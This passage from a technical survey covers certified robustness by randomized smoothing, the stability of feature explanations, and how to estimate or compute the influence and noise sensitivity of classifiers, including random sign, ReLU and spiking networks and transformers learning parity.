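The exhaustive search gives the true figure because it tried every possible attack. The certificate comes close to that figure for one flip, but for two flips it falls 15 percentage points short, missing pictures whose classification no attack could have changed. On digits, the average certified radius was 3.5 pixels, compared with 2.4 for certificates based on Gaussian noise. On ImageNet at r = 1, the Gaussian certificates reached 37.2%, compared with 53.8% for this one.

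Knowing more about the classifier closes part of the gap. If it is a decision tree that uses each bit at most once, a program can compute the smoothed score exactly and find the best attack by working up from the leaves. Lee and colleagues did this for molecules described by 1,024 bits, each recording whether a chemical substructure is present. One flip was always enough to move an ordinary tree's prediction from one extreme to the other. The smoothed tree was more robust. Its exact worst-case score differed from the general bound by an average of 0.36 for one flip and 0.40 for two, on a scale from 0 to 1.

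Others soon extended the method to new kinds of discrete data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats the labels of the training examples as the bits an adversary may flip. Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann designed a version for sparse data such as graphs, where most possible links are absent and uniform flipping would add far more false links than there are real ones. A deterministic alternative for graphs splits the links into groups and has the classifier vote once per group. According to *AuditVotes* (2025), the thinned-out graphs often reduce accuracy both with and without an attack. For text, *CluCERT* (2025) hides random words and replaces them with similar ones, while *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes parts of the text at an adaptive rate.

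The certified radii for text are still small. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a safety filter that reads text and images together, using memes whose text and image are harmful only in combination. When the adversary could only append tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text, smoothing the text alone certified 3.3 tokens on average. When it could replace any token, the average was 1.02. They attribute the low figure partly to the task, since changing one or two words is often enough to make a harmful prompt harmless. The filter also flags an input if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks unsafe, rather than taking a majority vote, so the certificate guarantees only that the share of unsafe-looking copies will stay above that threshold.

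More noise still gives a larger certified radius, but fewer examples get a certificate. In the same experiments, replacing half of the appended tokens instead of a tenth raised the average certified number from 2.3 to 4.0 but cut the share of examples with a certificate from 82% to 59%. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) found a similar trade-off in networks that reduce a picture to a list of yes-or-no concepts and then classify the list. Flipping the concept bits more often could raise the smoothed network's certified radius but lower its accuracy.

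The other obstacle is computing time. Each certificate by Delattre and colleagues takes 10,000 runs of the model, or about 500 seconds per input on a high-end graphics processor. A faster variant takes 44 seconds but certifies less.

### Explanations that survive added features

Smoothing can also test explanations. A feature attribution method ranks the parts of an input by how much they matter to a decision, and people often present the result by keeping the top quarter and blanking out the rest. If the classifier still answers "goldfish" from those parts alone, they seem to explain the answer. But in an example from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023), restoring one more image patch changed the answer to "axolotl".

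For a fixed picture, each bit of a mask records whether one patch is visible, and the prediction is a function of these bits. An explanation is stable if adding patches to it never changes the prediction. Checking this directly is infeasible, because with 64 patches, 16 of them in the explanation, there are 2^48 ways to add others. Xue and colleagues therefore require only that the prediction stay the same when any r patches are added.

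Their smoothing hides patches instead of flipping bits. It keeps each visible patch with probability λ, hides the rest, and averages the classifier's scores over many such masks. Flipping would reveal patches outside the explanation and leak information that the explanation is supposed to do without. The guarantee follows as before. Adding a patch matters only if the noise keeps it, so it moves each class's score by at most λ, and the decision survives

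r ≤ (gap between the two highest class scores) / (2λ)

additions. With two classes, the gap is twice the score's distance from 1/2, so this is the simple rule with λ in place of ρ. The proof doesn't need the patches to be hidden independently. Xue and colleagues use this freedom to generate all the masks from a single random number with 64 possible values, which lets them compute the average exactly from 64 runs, with no sampling error.

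At λ = 1/4, the bound can never certify more than two patches, however confident the classifier is. On 2,000 ImageNet pictures, heavier smoothing greatly reduced the accuracy of the older ResNet50 network, while transformers, which are less affected by missing patches, lost less. When Xue and colleagues attacked 250 of the explanations, many survived until the attack had changed up to half of the patches, so the certified radii are far below the real ones.

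Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, measure how often a classifier's answer stays the same when up to r randomly chosen features are added back to the input, rather than considering the worst case. Sampling can estimate this stability rate for any classifier, without smoothing. Estimating it to within 0.1 with 90% confidence takes 150 samples, regardless of the number of features. The estimates are still useful when 100 of an image's 196 patches are added, far beyond the range of the smoothing certificate. For image classifiers, LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, produced more stable explanations than gradient-based methods, and all of them were more stable than randomly chosen patches. The differences were less clear for a language model.

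The stability rate measures average-case robustness, as noise sensitivity does, while this certificate concerns the worst case, as adversarial distance does. An explanation can have a rate near 1 and still fail when someone picks the right patch to add, and Jin and colleagues warn that their guarantees may not be enough where the stakes are high. The average also depends little on small additions, because most of the possible additions of up to r patches are close to the maximum size. If 147 patches are hidden and r is 10, about 93% of them contain exactly ten patches.

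Light smoothing, with λ of at least 1/2, usually raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues use Boolean analysis to explain why. Fourier coefficients are awkward to use here because randomly hiding patches moves weight from each set to its subsets instead of shrinking it in place. They therefore write the score as a weighted sum of ANDs, each equal to 1 if all the patches in some set T are visible. An AND stays equal to 1 under the noise only if every patch in T stays visible, so smoothing multiplies its weight by λ^|T|. Adding patches to an explanation can switch on only ANDs that contain at least one new patch, and smoothing multiplies the weight of each of these by at most λ. Their upper bound on how often the answer changes is therefore also multiplied by λ.

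The printed proof counts only ANDs made entirely of new patches and omits those that mix new and old patches. Including them makes the bound larger but does not change the factor λ. The bound also assumes that smoothing leaves the score equally far from the decision boundary, which may not hold under heavy smoothing.

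## Measuring influence in a trained classifier

A trained network is a program, and nobody can read its influences off its weights. Anyone who can run the program on inputs of their choice can estimate them, though. The procedure for coordinate i is:

1. Draw a string x by tossing a fair coin for each bit.
2. Run the classifier on x.
3. Flip bit i and run the classifier again.
4. Record 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree.
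5. Do this m times and average the records.

The expected value of the average is the influence. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). Setting this bound to 5% gives m = ln 40/(2ε²), or about 18,400 pairs for an error of 0.01. This number doesn't depend on the number of bits or the size of the network, although a larger network takes longer to run. Cutting the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many pairs.

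The same random strings can be used to estimate the influence of every coordinate. For 256 pixels, about 46,200 strings are enough to estimate all the influences to within 0.01 simultaneously, with 95% confidence. Each string takes one run of the classifier, plus one for each flip, for a total of 11.9 million runs. For a monotone classifier or a linear threshold function, the influences are single-bit Fourier coefficients (up to sign), so they can be estimated without flips by averaging f(x) · x_i. This takes 185,000 strings for the same accuracy, with one run per string.

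An error of 0.01 can be too large. In the tribes classifier on 1,001 bits, each influence is 0.0051, and estimating it to within 10% of its value takes about 75,000 pairs. Sampling also can't show that an influence is exactly 0. If none of 18,400 flips changes the answer, the influence is below about 0.00016 with 95% confidence.

### Total influence

The obvious way to estimate total influence is to flip a random coordinate in each pair and multiply the average by n, but this also multiplies the error by n. To get the total influence of a 256-bit classifier to within 0.01, the average has to be accurate to 0.01/256. This takes 256² times as many pairs as an accuracy of 0.01 would, or 1.2 billion. Ron, Rubinfeld and colleagues (2011), in *Approximating the Influence of a Monotone Boolean Function in O(√n) Query Complexity*, note that on the order of (n/ε)² queries are unavoidable when the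 total influence is large.

Researchers often accept a rough estimate of total influence. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) divide average sensitivity by n to compare networks on strings of different lengths. For strings longer than ten bits, they average over 10,000 random strings. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error in that ratio is at most 0.014 with 95% confidence. Multiplying by n to get total influence raises this bound to 0.27 for 20 bits and 2.7 for 200 bits.

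For a fixed relative error, the number of pairs needed is proportional to n/I[f]. An estimate within 10% takes about 15,000 pairs for majority on 1,001 bits and 384,000 for a dictator. The dictator needs more because only one of the 1,001 possible bit flips changes its answer. Ron and colleagues prove that no method that works for all classifiers can improve on n/I[f] by more than a constant factor.

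### Faster methods for monotone classifiers

For monotone classifiers they do improve on it. Their program starts at a random string and turns w of its +1s into −1s, one at a time in random order. The answer can change from +1 to −1 but never back, so two runs of the classifier, one at each end of the walk, show whether any of the w steps crossed the boundary. When w is well below √n, a walk crosses the boundary with probability close to w · I[f]/n. On majority with 1,001 bits, a single random flip changes the answer 2.5% of the time, while a ten-step walk does so 23.6% of the time.

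Lengthening the walk eventually stops helping. For majority, a walk crosses the boundary only if it starts at most w steps above it, and most random strings lie within a few multiples of √n of the middle. The resulting number of queries is of order √n · log n/I[f], and Ron and colleagues show that this is nearly the best possible. But the constants in the proof are very conservative. For 10% accuracy, they give a walk of at least one step only when the input has about 20 million bits or more.

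Estimating noise sensitivity to within 0.01 also takes 18,400 pairs, with random noise replacing the single flip. For monotone classifiers at low noise rates, *Approximating the noise sensitivity of a monotone Boolean function* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2019) gives an algorithm that reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of up to about √n when the error is relative. The algorithm applies the noise in two phases, first the flips from +1 to −1 and then the flips from −1 to +1. An answer of +1 ends up as −1 only if the first phase changes it and the second doesn't change it back. The first phase changes it with probability about δ · I[f]/2, which the walks estimate. To estimate how often the change survives, the algorithm finds a crossing edge by binary search along a walk, generates random noise that passes through that edge, and runs the second phase.

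Since changes in both directions are equally likely, noise sensitivity is about δ · I[f] times the share of changes that the second phase does not undo. For majority on 1,001 bits at δ = 0.01, δ · I[f] is 0.25 and the noise sensitivity is 0.063, so the second phase undoes about three quarters of the changes. The saving is largest at δ = 1/n and disappears once δ reaches about 1/√n.

### Exact influence

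An exact influence is a count over all 2^n inputs, and there is no general shortcut. According to Shi and colleagues, even for a single neuron it is NP-hard to decide whether a coordinate's influence is above 0, meaning whether the neuron ever uses that coordinate.

Counting is easy if the classifier has a suitable form, such as an ordered binary decision diagram. This is a flow chart that tests the bits in a fixed order and merges branches that continue identically. To find the share of inputs with the answer +1, a program starts at the ends of the diagram and works back, giving each test the average of the shares on its two branches. To compute the influence of bit i, it makes two copies of the diagram, one with the bit fixed at +1 and one with it fixed at −1, then follows both together and counts the inputs on which they disagree.

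A neuron whose weights are small whole numbers has a small diagram, because the diagram only has to track the running total. Its size is at most of order n times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold. In 2003, Chan and Darwiche showed how to build such diagrams for naive Bayes classifiers, and Darwiche and other colleagues later used them to explain and check classifiers based on Bayesian networks. Shi, Darwiche and colleagues extended the approach to whole neural networks. They turn each neuron into a diagram, connect the diagrams in the same way as the neurons, and convert the result into a circuit in which the inputs of every AND depend on different bits and no two inputs of an OR are true together. Probabilities then multiply at each AND and add at each OR, so one pass through the circuit gives an exact count of the inputs for which the network outputs 1.

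They used such a circuit to find the pixels that don't affect the answer of a network that tells a handwritten 0 from a 1. These include a strip along the right and bottom borders that no part of the network reads. Most of the other pixels are unate, meaning that turning one on can only push the answer in one direction. The circuit also gives m, the share of pictures with the answer "1" in which a given pixel is on. If the network answers "1" on a share q of all pictures, the influence of a unate pixel is 2q · |2m − 1|.

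The mean adversarial distance takes more computation. The program starts with all inputs that get the same answer, removes those that a single flip can take out of the set, and repeats this on the remaining inputs. An input removed in round k has adversarial distance k. Shi and colleagues did this for two networks that distinguish a 1 from a 2. The networks have the same architecture and differ only in the random numbers used to start their training.

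| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test pictures | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Mean adversarial distance, all 2^256 pictures | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Largest adversarial distance | 27 | 13 |
| Mean adversarial distance, test pictures | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The accuracies differ by little more than one point, but changing Network 1's answer on a random picture takes three times as many flips. The theorem on neighbourhoods shows that part of this advantage is an artefact of using random pictures. A balanced classifier on 256 bits has a mean adversarial distance of at most about 7, so Network 1's mean of 11.77 is possible only if it gives the same answer to at least about 90% of random pictures. Its lead on the test pictures is smaller but still clear.

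Exact methods run out of memory quickly. Shi and colleagues compiled a single neuron with 256 inputs after rounding its weights to two digits, which kept the accuracy at 98.6%, but all ten attempts with five digits failed. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) aims to build smaller diagrams of single neurons, which lead to a smaller circuit for the network.

### Biased bits

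The main objection to all these numbers, as Network 1 shows, is that real inputs are not fair coin tosses. The mildest departure from fair coin tosses keeps the bits independent but lets each be −1 with a probability p other than 1/2. The sampling procedure and the computation it takes stay the same, but the influences can change greatly. The table gives the probability that a coordinate is pivotal for each of the five classifiers on 15 bits.

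| Classifier on 15 bits | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator, its own bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.00016 | 0.209 | 0.00016 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 10^−14 | 0.00006 | 0.229 |
| Tribes, five blocks of three | 0.0100 | 0.147 | 0.0044 |

With fair coins, majority's coordinates have more than 3,000 times the influence of AND's. At p = 0.9, AND's coordinates have more than 1,000 times the influence of majority's. A ranking of classifiers by influence is therefore always relative to a distribution. (For monotone classifiers, averaging the pivotal chance over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, as *On Boolean PCSPs with Polynomial Threshold Polymorphisms* recalls.)

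Definitions of influence for biased bits differ by a factor. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (Heckel, Schober and Bossert, 2011) uses the chance that a bit is pivotal, as in the table, to study how the genes of the bacterium *E. coli* switch one another on and off. Boolean Zoo multiplies this chance by 4p(1 − p), and so does *Concentration on the Boolean hypercube via pathwise stochastic analysis* (2019), which gives every bit its own p. With this factor, the influence of bit i still equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of the sets containing i. The expansion uses (x_i − mean)/(standard deviation) in place of x_i, because products of biased bits no longer average to 0.

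Filmus and Minzer define influence by redrawing the coordinate from its own distribution instead of flipping it. The redrawn bit differs from the old one with probability 2p(1 − p), so when outputs are 0 and 1, influence under their definition is the probability that the coordinate is pivotal times 2p(1 − p). For AND at p = 0.9, the three definitions give 0.229, 0.082 and 0.041.

The gap is much wider for rare words. The earlier filter for 1,000 rare words, each found in one message in 1,000, has a total influence of 368 by flipping, 1.47 with the factor 4p(1 − p) and 0.74 by redrawing. Flipping a random word changes the verdict 37% of the time, nearly always by adding a forbidden word to a message that had none. Redrawing a word usually leaves it absent. The flipping figure applies to an adversary or a fault that can insert any word, and the redrawing figure applies to ordinary variation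 between messages.

### Features that go together

Correlation between bits causes a deeper problem, because flipping one bit can produce an impossible input. Suppose a filter reads two bits, whether a message contains a link and whether it contains a link to an unknown site. Half of all messages have no link, 30% have only links to known sites, and 20% have a link to an unknown site. Flipping the first bit for any message in the last group gives an input that has a link to an unknown site but no link.

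Filter A flags a message if the second bit is set, and filter B flags it if both bits are set. The filters give the same output on every message that can occur, but the bits have different influences in the two filters because the outputs differ on 01, a string that cannot occur.

| How the influence is measured | Filter A: link, unknown link | Filter B: link, unknown link |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a bit of a uniformly random string | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
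| Flip a bit of a real message | 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.5 |
| Redraw a bit, given the other bit | 0, 0.24 | 0, 0.24 |

Starting from real messages does not remove the difference, because the flip still moves the input away from them. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) makes the same point with credit decisions in a population where the young have low incomes and the old have high ones. A classifier that relies on age and one that relies on income can make nearly identical decisions there, but their agreement on the data does not limit how much their feature influences can differ away from it.

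Redrawing each bit from the values that occur alongside the other bit treats the two filters alike, but it can miss a bit that a filter relies on. If two bits are always equal and a filter reads only one of them, redrawing that bit given the other never changes it, so both bits get an influence of 0. A program accepts any string, including an impossible one, so its inputs can instead be set by force. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for doing this because the inputs cause the program's output, however the real features behind them are related.

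The right view depends on what can go wrong. A bug in the code that extracts links could set one bit without the other, and then filters A and B would behave differently. If only the messages vary, the two filters always behave the same.

In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015) measure influence using only the records in a dataset. They count the pairs of classified records that differ only in feature i and have different answers. The three possible kinds of message include one such pair for the second bit and none for the first, so both filters again get the same result. If the data contain every string of n bits once, the count is proportional to ordinary influence. Datta and colleagues also give a version that weights each record, for example by how often it occurs.

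Three requirements determine the count up to a constant factor. A feature that never changes an answer must get 0. Relabelling features or their values must make no difference. If two data sets share their positive records but have separate negative ones, or the reverse, a feature's influences in the two sets must add up to its influence in the combined set. Replacing the last requirement with Shapley's additivity would force every influence to be 0.

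To test the measure, they simulated 1,200 browser users with different settings for gender, age and language and recorded the advertisements that Google showed them. Across 55 frequent advertisements, the influence of language averaged 0.033. The highest value was 0.167, for an advertisement in Spanish that Google served only to browsers set to Spanish.

That experiment had only 12 possible profiles, and the simulated users covered them all. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary data set may contain no two records that differ in only one feature, which is likely for scanned digits with 256 pixels. The count is then 0 for every feature, however the classifier works. *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems* (2024) starts from their measure and proposes another, also related to cooperative game theory, for features that depend on one another.

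### Grey levels and real numbers

A pixel with 256 shades of grey has no single opposite to flip to, but a program can still pick a new shade for it at random. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* defines influence for any independent coordinates. The influence of coordinate i is the variance of the answer as i varies and the other coordinates stay fixed, averaged over the values of the others. For a fair bit, the variance of a ±1 answer is 1 if the bit is pivotal and 0 if it isn't, so this agrees with the usual definition. But a coordinate that alone determines the answer can now have an influence below 1. For example, if a classifier only checks whether one pixel has one of the six brightest shades, and all shades are equally likely, that pixel has an influence of 0.09.

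*Geometric influences* (Keller, Mossel and Sen, 2009) introduced another measure for real-valued inputs. It adds up the probability density at the points where the answer changes along each line in direction i, then averages over the lines. The result is roughly the chance that a tiny shift of coordinate i changes the answer, divided by the size of the shift. For a smooth score, the counterpart is the average absolute value of the partial derivative with respect to coordinate i. *Perimeters, uniform enlargement and high dimensions* (2014) gives conditions on the distribution under which an analogue of the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem holds for this measure.

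Geometric influence can differ sharply from influence on bits. The classifier that outputs the sign of 100x1 + 99x2 + 2x3 is 3-bit majority on ±1 inputs, so each coordinate has influence 1/2. If the inputs are instead independent standard normal variables, a coordinate's geometric influence is its weight divided by the product of √(2π) and the length of the weight vector, so the three influences are 0.283, 0.281 and 0.006. The third input matters as much as the others on bits only because the first two terms nearly cancel when x1 and x2 have opposite signs. With normal inputs, the first two terms rarely come that close to canceling.

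Language models turn each token into a list of real numbers, so *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) uses geometric influence to compare tokens.

### Words

A sentence is harder to perturb than a picture, since replacing a word at random usually produces nonsense. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) therefore uses a language model, XLNet, to generate replacements that fit the rest of the sentence. A second model, RoBERTa, trained on the task, scores each altered sentence between −1 and 1. The sensitivity of a group of words is the variance of this score over ten replacements.

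In the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", XLNet replaced "seductive" with words such as "charming" and "stylish". All ten versions were positive, so the sensitivity was 0. Replacing the whole phrase before "movie" can turn the review negative, so the measure includes groups of words. Hahn and colleagues split the sentence into separate groups, add up their sensitivities, and take the split with the largest total. This is a version of block sensitivity that weights changes by how plausible they are. With fair bits and groups of one bit each, the total is the ordinary sensitivity s(f,x).

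Trying every group of tokens is impossible for long sentences, so they tried runs of up to eight adjacent tokens and combinations of larger pieces. On 20 short reviews, where a full search was feasible, this shortcut lowered the average from 1.59 to 1.35 but kept almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.95).

Among 15 language tasks, judging the sentiment of a review had low block sensitivity, with most inputs below 3. Tasks that need some reasoning, such as deciding whether one text implies another, had the highest averages. A simple classifier that averages word representations improved less over the baseline of always guessing the most common answer on tasks with higher sensitivity (a correlation of −0.71). RoBERTa showed no such relation. Hahn and colleagues also prove that a score computed smoothly from an average of local features has a block sensitivity below a fixed limit, however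 long the text. The majority function can exceed this limit because its output jumps at the threshold.

As a check on the two models, human readers labelled the altered sentences. Sensitivities based on their labels correlated with RoBERTa's at 0.85 for reviews and 0.91 for implication. The readers also judged that 11% to 18% of the altered sentences made no sense, so even a language model's replacements sometimes produce sentences unlike real inputs.

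High sensitivity on this measure is not a defect, because Hahn and colleagues look for plausible changes that alter the true label, and a good classifier has to change its answer accordingly. An adversarial example, by contrast, changes the classifier's answer while the true label stays the same. Low sensitivity can even be a bad sign. On the implication task, a weaker network that did no better than chance had a sensitivity of about 0.5 on every input.

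## Influence and noise sensitivity in neural networks

Sampling measures one trained network at a time, while theorems can cover a whole architecture, usually by drawing the weights at random. Training starts from random weights, so if nearly all settings of the weights share a property, a trained network lacks it only if training removes it. Results for random networks vary widely. In some, flipping a single input bit changes the output half the time, while others keep the same output after hundreds of flips chosen to change it.

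### Random networks of threshold neurons

*Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist, 2023) studies networks whose neurons all output +1 or −1. The input has n bits, and each layer has n neurons. Every neuron outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution. A final classifier h, such as another linear threshold function, maps the last layer's outputs to the network's answer.

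Take two inputs that differ in a share v of their bits. A neuron in the first layer gives them different outputs with probability

g(v) = (2/π) · arctan √(v/(1 − v)).

The function g(v) equals arccos(1 − 2v)/π, the limiting noise sensitivity of majority, and the same rotation argument proves it. For small v it is close to (2/π)√v, which is far larger than v. Neurons in a layer have independent weights, so the two inputs produce different outputs in a share of about g(v) of the neurons in the first layer, about g(g(v)) in the second, and so on. With 1,001 bits, flipping one bit changes about 20 neurons in the first layer, 91 in the second, 195 in the third and 291 in the fourth. The share rises towards one half, where the outputs for one input give no information about the outputs for the other.

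Jonasson and colleagues prove that if the depth grows with n, however slowly, the network is noise sensitive for nearly every draw of the weights. If the depth stays below a fixed limit and h is noise stable, the family is noise stable.

The stability result is of little practical use, because each extra layer roughly squares the noise rate that the network can tolerate. For noise to change at most 10% of the answers of a very wide network with a linear h, the noise rate must be below 2.4% with no hidden layer, 0.15% with one, 0.0005% with two, and about 7 × 10^−11 with three. At that last rate, an input would need more than ten billion bits for noise to flip one of them on average.

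The result for growing depth holds for any two inputs that are neither equal nor exact opposites, including pictures of real handwriting. Suppose that h reverses its answer when all its inputs are reversed, and that the depth grows faster than log n. Then, for any given input and nearly every draw of the weights, about half of the strings at a fixed distance from the input get the opposite answer. At distance 1, about n/2 coordinates are therefore pivotal, as many as if the labels had been chosen at random.

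Training makes weights depend on one another. Jonasson and colleagues imitate this crudely by giving the neurons in a layer similar weights, with correlation ρ between any two. If ρ is above 1 − ln ln n/(18 ln n) (98.4% for 1,001 bits), the network is noise stable at any depth for a suitable h, such as majority. The neurons are then nearly copies of one another, so two similar inputs usually produce the same output from the whole layer, and every later layer is then the same for both inputs. For positive ρ below 1 − 4(ln ln n)³/ln n, a deep enough network is noise sensitive again. That bound is negative until n reaches about 10^700, so the second result only describes behavior as n goes to infinity.

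Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position. Jonasson and colleagues analyse a filter that takes the majority of three neighbouring bits, in layers that repeat until a single output remains. The result depends on the stride, which is how far the filter moves between applications. With stride 1, two equal neighbours stay equal in every later layer, so the output is the value of the pair of equal neighbours closest to the centre of the input. Finding this pair requires reading fewer than four bits on average, so noise at rate 0.01 changes less than 4% of outputs, however long the input is.

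With stride 3 the filters do not overlap, and the network computes a majority of majorities of majorities. Each level multiplies a small rate of disagreement by about 1.5, which is the total influence of 3-bit majority. After ten levels, on 59,049 bits, noise at rate 0.01 changes 27% of the network's outputs, compared with 6.4% for an ordinary majority vote. Stride 2, where neighbouring filters share one bit, also gives a noise-sensitive family of networks.

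The stable network with stride 1 is easy to attack. An adversary can always change its answer with at most two flips, by setting the centre bit and one of its neighbours to the opposite of the current answer.

### Why ReLU networks behave differently

Most networks in use do not have sign neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Giacomo De Palma, Bobak Kiani and Seth Lloyd proved in 2019 that, for a very wide random ReLU network and any given input, the nearest string that the network classifies differently is on average at least of order √(n/ln n) bit flips away.

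A rough calculation explains this figure. In a very wide random network, the score before the final sign behaves like a normal variable, and a typical score is about 1 when measured in standard deviations. Flipping k bits changes the score of a ReLU network by a random amount of order √(k/n). The adversary can choose among at most n^k sets of k bits, and the largest of that many normal variables is at most about √(2k · ln n) standard deviations. The best k flips therefore move the score by about k · √(ln n/n), leaving out constants, which reaches 1 when k is about √(n/ln n). For a million bits, that is about 270 flips, compared with an average of 399 for majority, the hardest balanced classifier to attack.

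The choice of neuron explains most of the gap between the two results. A sign neuron's output jumps from −1 to +1 when its weighted sum barely crosses 0, so each layer increases a small share of disagreement to roughly its square root. A ReLU neuron's output never changes by more than its weighted sum does, so it doesn't amplify small differences. The table gives the share of answers that change in very wide networks with random normal weights and a linear final classifier. It uses g for the sign neurons and the corresponding formula for ReLU, which Haris and colleagues also derive.

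| Hidden layers | Sign, noise at rate 0.01 | ReLU, noise at rate 0.01 | Sign, one random flip in 1,001 bits | ReLU, one random flip in 1,001 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 16% | 6.2% | 9% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 26% | 6.1% | 19% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 34% | 6.0% | 29% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 46% | 5.6% | 44% | 1.9% |

Part of the ReLU network's stability comes from giving one answer more often than the other, as AND does. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the outputs for any two inputs are somewhat similar, and the similarity grows with each layer. With three hidden layers, two unrelated random strings get different answers only 29% of the time, compared with 50% for a balanced classifier.

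The order of the limits matters too. De Palma and colleagues fix the depth and let the width grow, while Jonasson and colleagues get noise sensitivity by letting the depth grow as well.

### Spiking networks

Spiking networks imitate biological neurons more closely and can run on low-power chips. A spiking neuron adds up its weighted inputs over several time steps. Whenever the total passes a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and subtracts the threshold from the total. The classifier picks the class whose output neuron spikes most often.

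Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025), in *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, adapt the method of Jonasson and colleagues to spiking neural networks. A spike is a yes-or-no event, so the bound again contains a square root. For an input that is constant over time, flipping a share v of its bits changes a random neuron's output at step t with probability at most of order t² · √v. For a classifier with L layers, the bound grows like v^(1/2^(2L+1)), multiplied by a power of log n and by factors for the number of time steps and classes. This bound tends to 0 as n grows if the number of flipped bits is at most of order √n.

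With three layers, the exponent is 1/128. When √n inputs are flipped, the bound is below 1 only if n is above about 10^1,300, even ignoring its constants. Simulations of random networks with up to five layers and 10,000 inputs are more informative. In them, depth seemed to matter more than the number of time steps, and the theorem overestimated its effect.

Araya and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits of 784 pixels until they classified 98% of the training pictures correctly. They perturbed each test picture 100 times, with flip rates from 1/n to 1/√n. The trained networks changed their answers much less often than networks with random weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, training accuracy reached only 84% and the improvement over random weights was smaller.

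These tests flip components at random, and Araya and colleagues leave the distance to the nearest differently classified input as an open question. The number of strings within √n flips is exponential in √n, and their bound on the probability that a given string is classified differently is much too large to show that none of them is. De Palma and colleagues could show this for ReLU networks because the score of such a network is close to a normal variable, whose large deviations are extremely rare.

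### Why parity is hard for transformers

Transformers are the architecture behind today's language models. In each layer, every position in the input string takes a weighted average of information from all positions, a step called attention. A small network then processes the result, and layer normalisation rescales it to a standard size. A transformer that reads a string of bits and answers yes or no is a Boolean classifier.

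In 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues found early experimental evidence that transformers are biased toward classifiers with low average sensitivity. Transformers computed less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one token at a time, both with random weights and after training. When the correct rule depended on only a few bits, transformers learned it almost perfectly even if some training labels were wrong, while LSTMs overfitted.

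Parity is the standard example of a function that is hard for transformers to learn. Chiang and Cholak (2022) showed that some settings of a transformer's weights compute parity at every length, but training does not find them. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute this failure to the shape of the weight space.

Attention averages over n positions, so one flipped bit typically changes the result by about 1/n. To compute parity, the network must magnify this tiny change until it reverses the answer. Layer normalisation can do so, because it divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation. If the numbers are almost equal, the division enlarges their differences enormously. Hahn and Rofin call the total magnification the blowup. For a transformer with H attention heads per layer (parallel copies of the averaging step), they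 prove that

C · (average of blowup²) ≥ I[f]/√(n · ln n) − H/n,

where C depends on the size of the weights. For majority the right side tends to 0 as n grows. For parity it is about 12 on 1,001 bits and 269 on a million, so longer strings require larger weights or a larger blowup.

A large blowup requires certain numbers to nearly coincide, and a small random change to the weights destroys it. Hahn and Rofin measure how much the output changes, on average over inputs, when the weights move a tiny distance in a random direction. For a transformer with answers +1 and −1, the mean squared change on long strings is at least about I[f]/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the number of values per position grows. For parity, this lower bound approaches a value close to 1, which is the mean squared error of a network that outputs 0 on every string. The weights that compute parity are therefore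 isolated points, surrounded by weights that compute something much less sensitive. For dictator and majority, I[f]/n tends to 0, so the theorem places no constraint on them.

To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, using strings of 4 to 30 bits and ten random initializations for each function and length. They then added small random noise to the weights of the networks that had learned their function. The resulting error rose steadily with length for parity. For the other functions it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on parity with 25 bits, the network became fragile at exactly the point in training when its loss fell to 0.

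In a second experiment, Hahn and Rofin drew random functions on 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings. The transformers then labelled all 1,024 strings, including those they had not seen. The labellings had lower average sensitivity than the original functions, and it was lower still with fewer training examples. No learner can predict the missing labels of a random function, so the experiment isolates the transformers' own bias toward low sensitivity. It gives no evidence that this bias leads to correct answers.

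A transformer can remove this obstacle by writing out intermediate steps. It writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, combining one new bit with the previous result each time. Each step has low sensitivity, and the error from small changes to the weights stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. But the final answer is still parity, so flipping any input bit still reverses it. Low sensitivity at each step therefore makes a function easy to learn but does not make the final answer more stable.

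Hahn and Rofin point out that their theorem describes the limit of long strings, applies to transformers that can look both ahead and back, and concerns the space of weights rather than training.

### Inputs that no single flip can change

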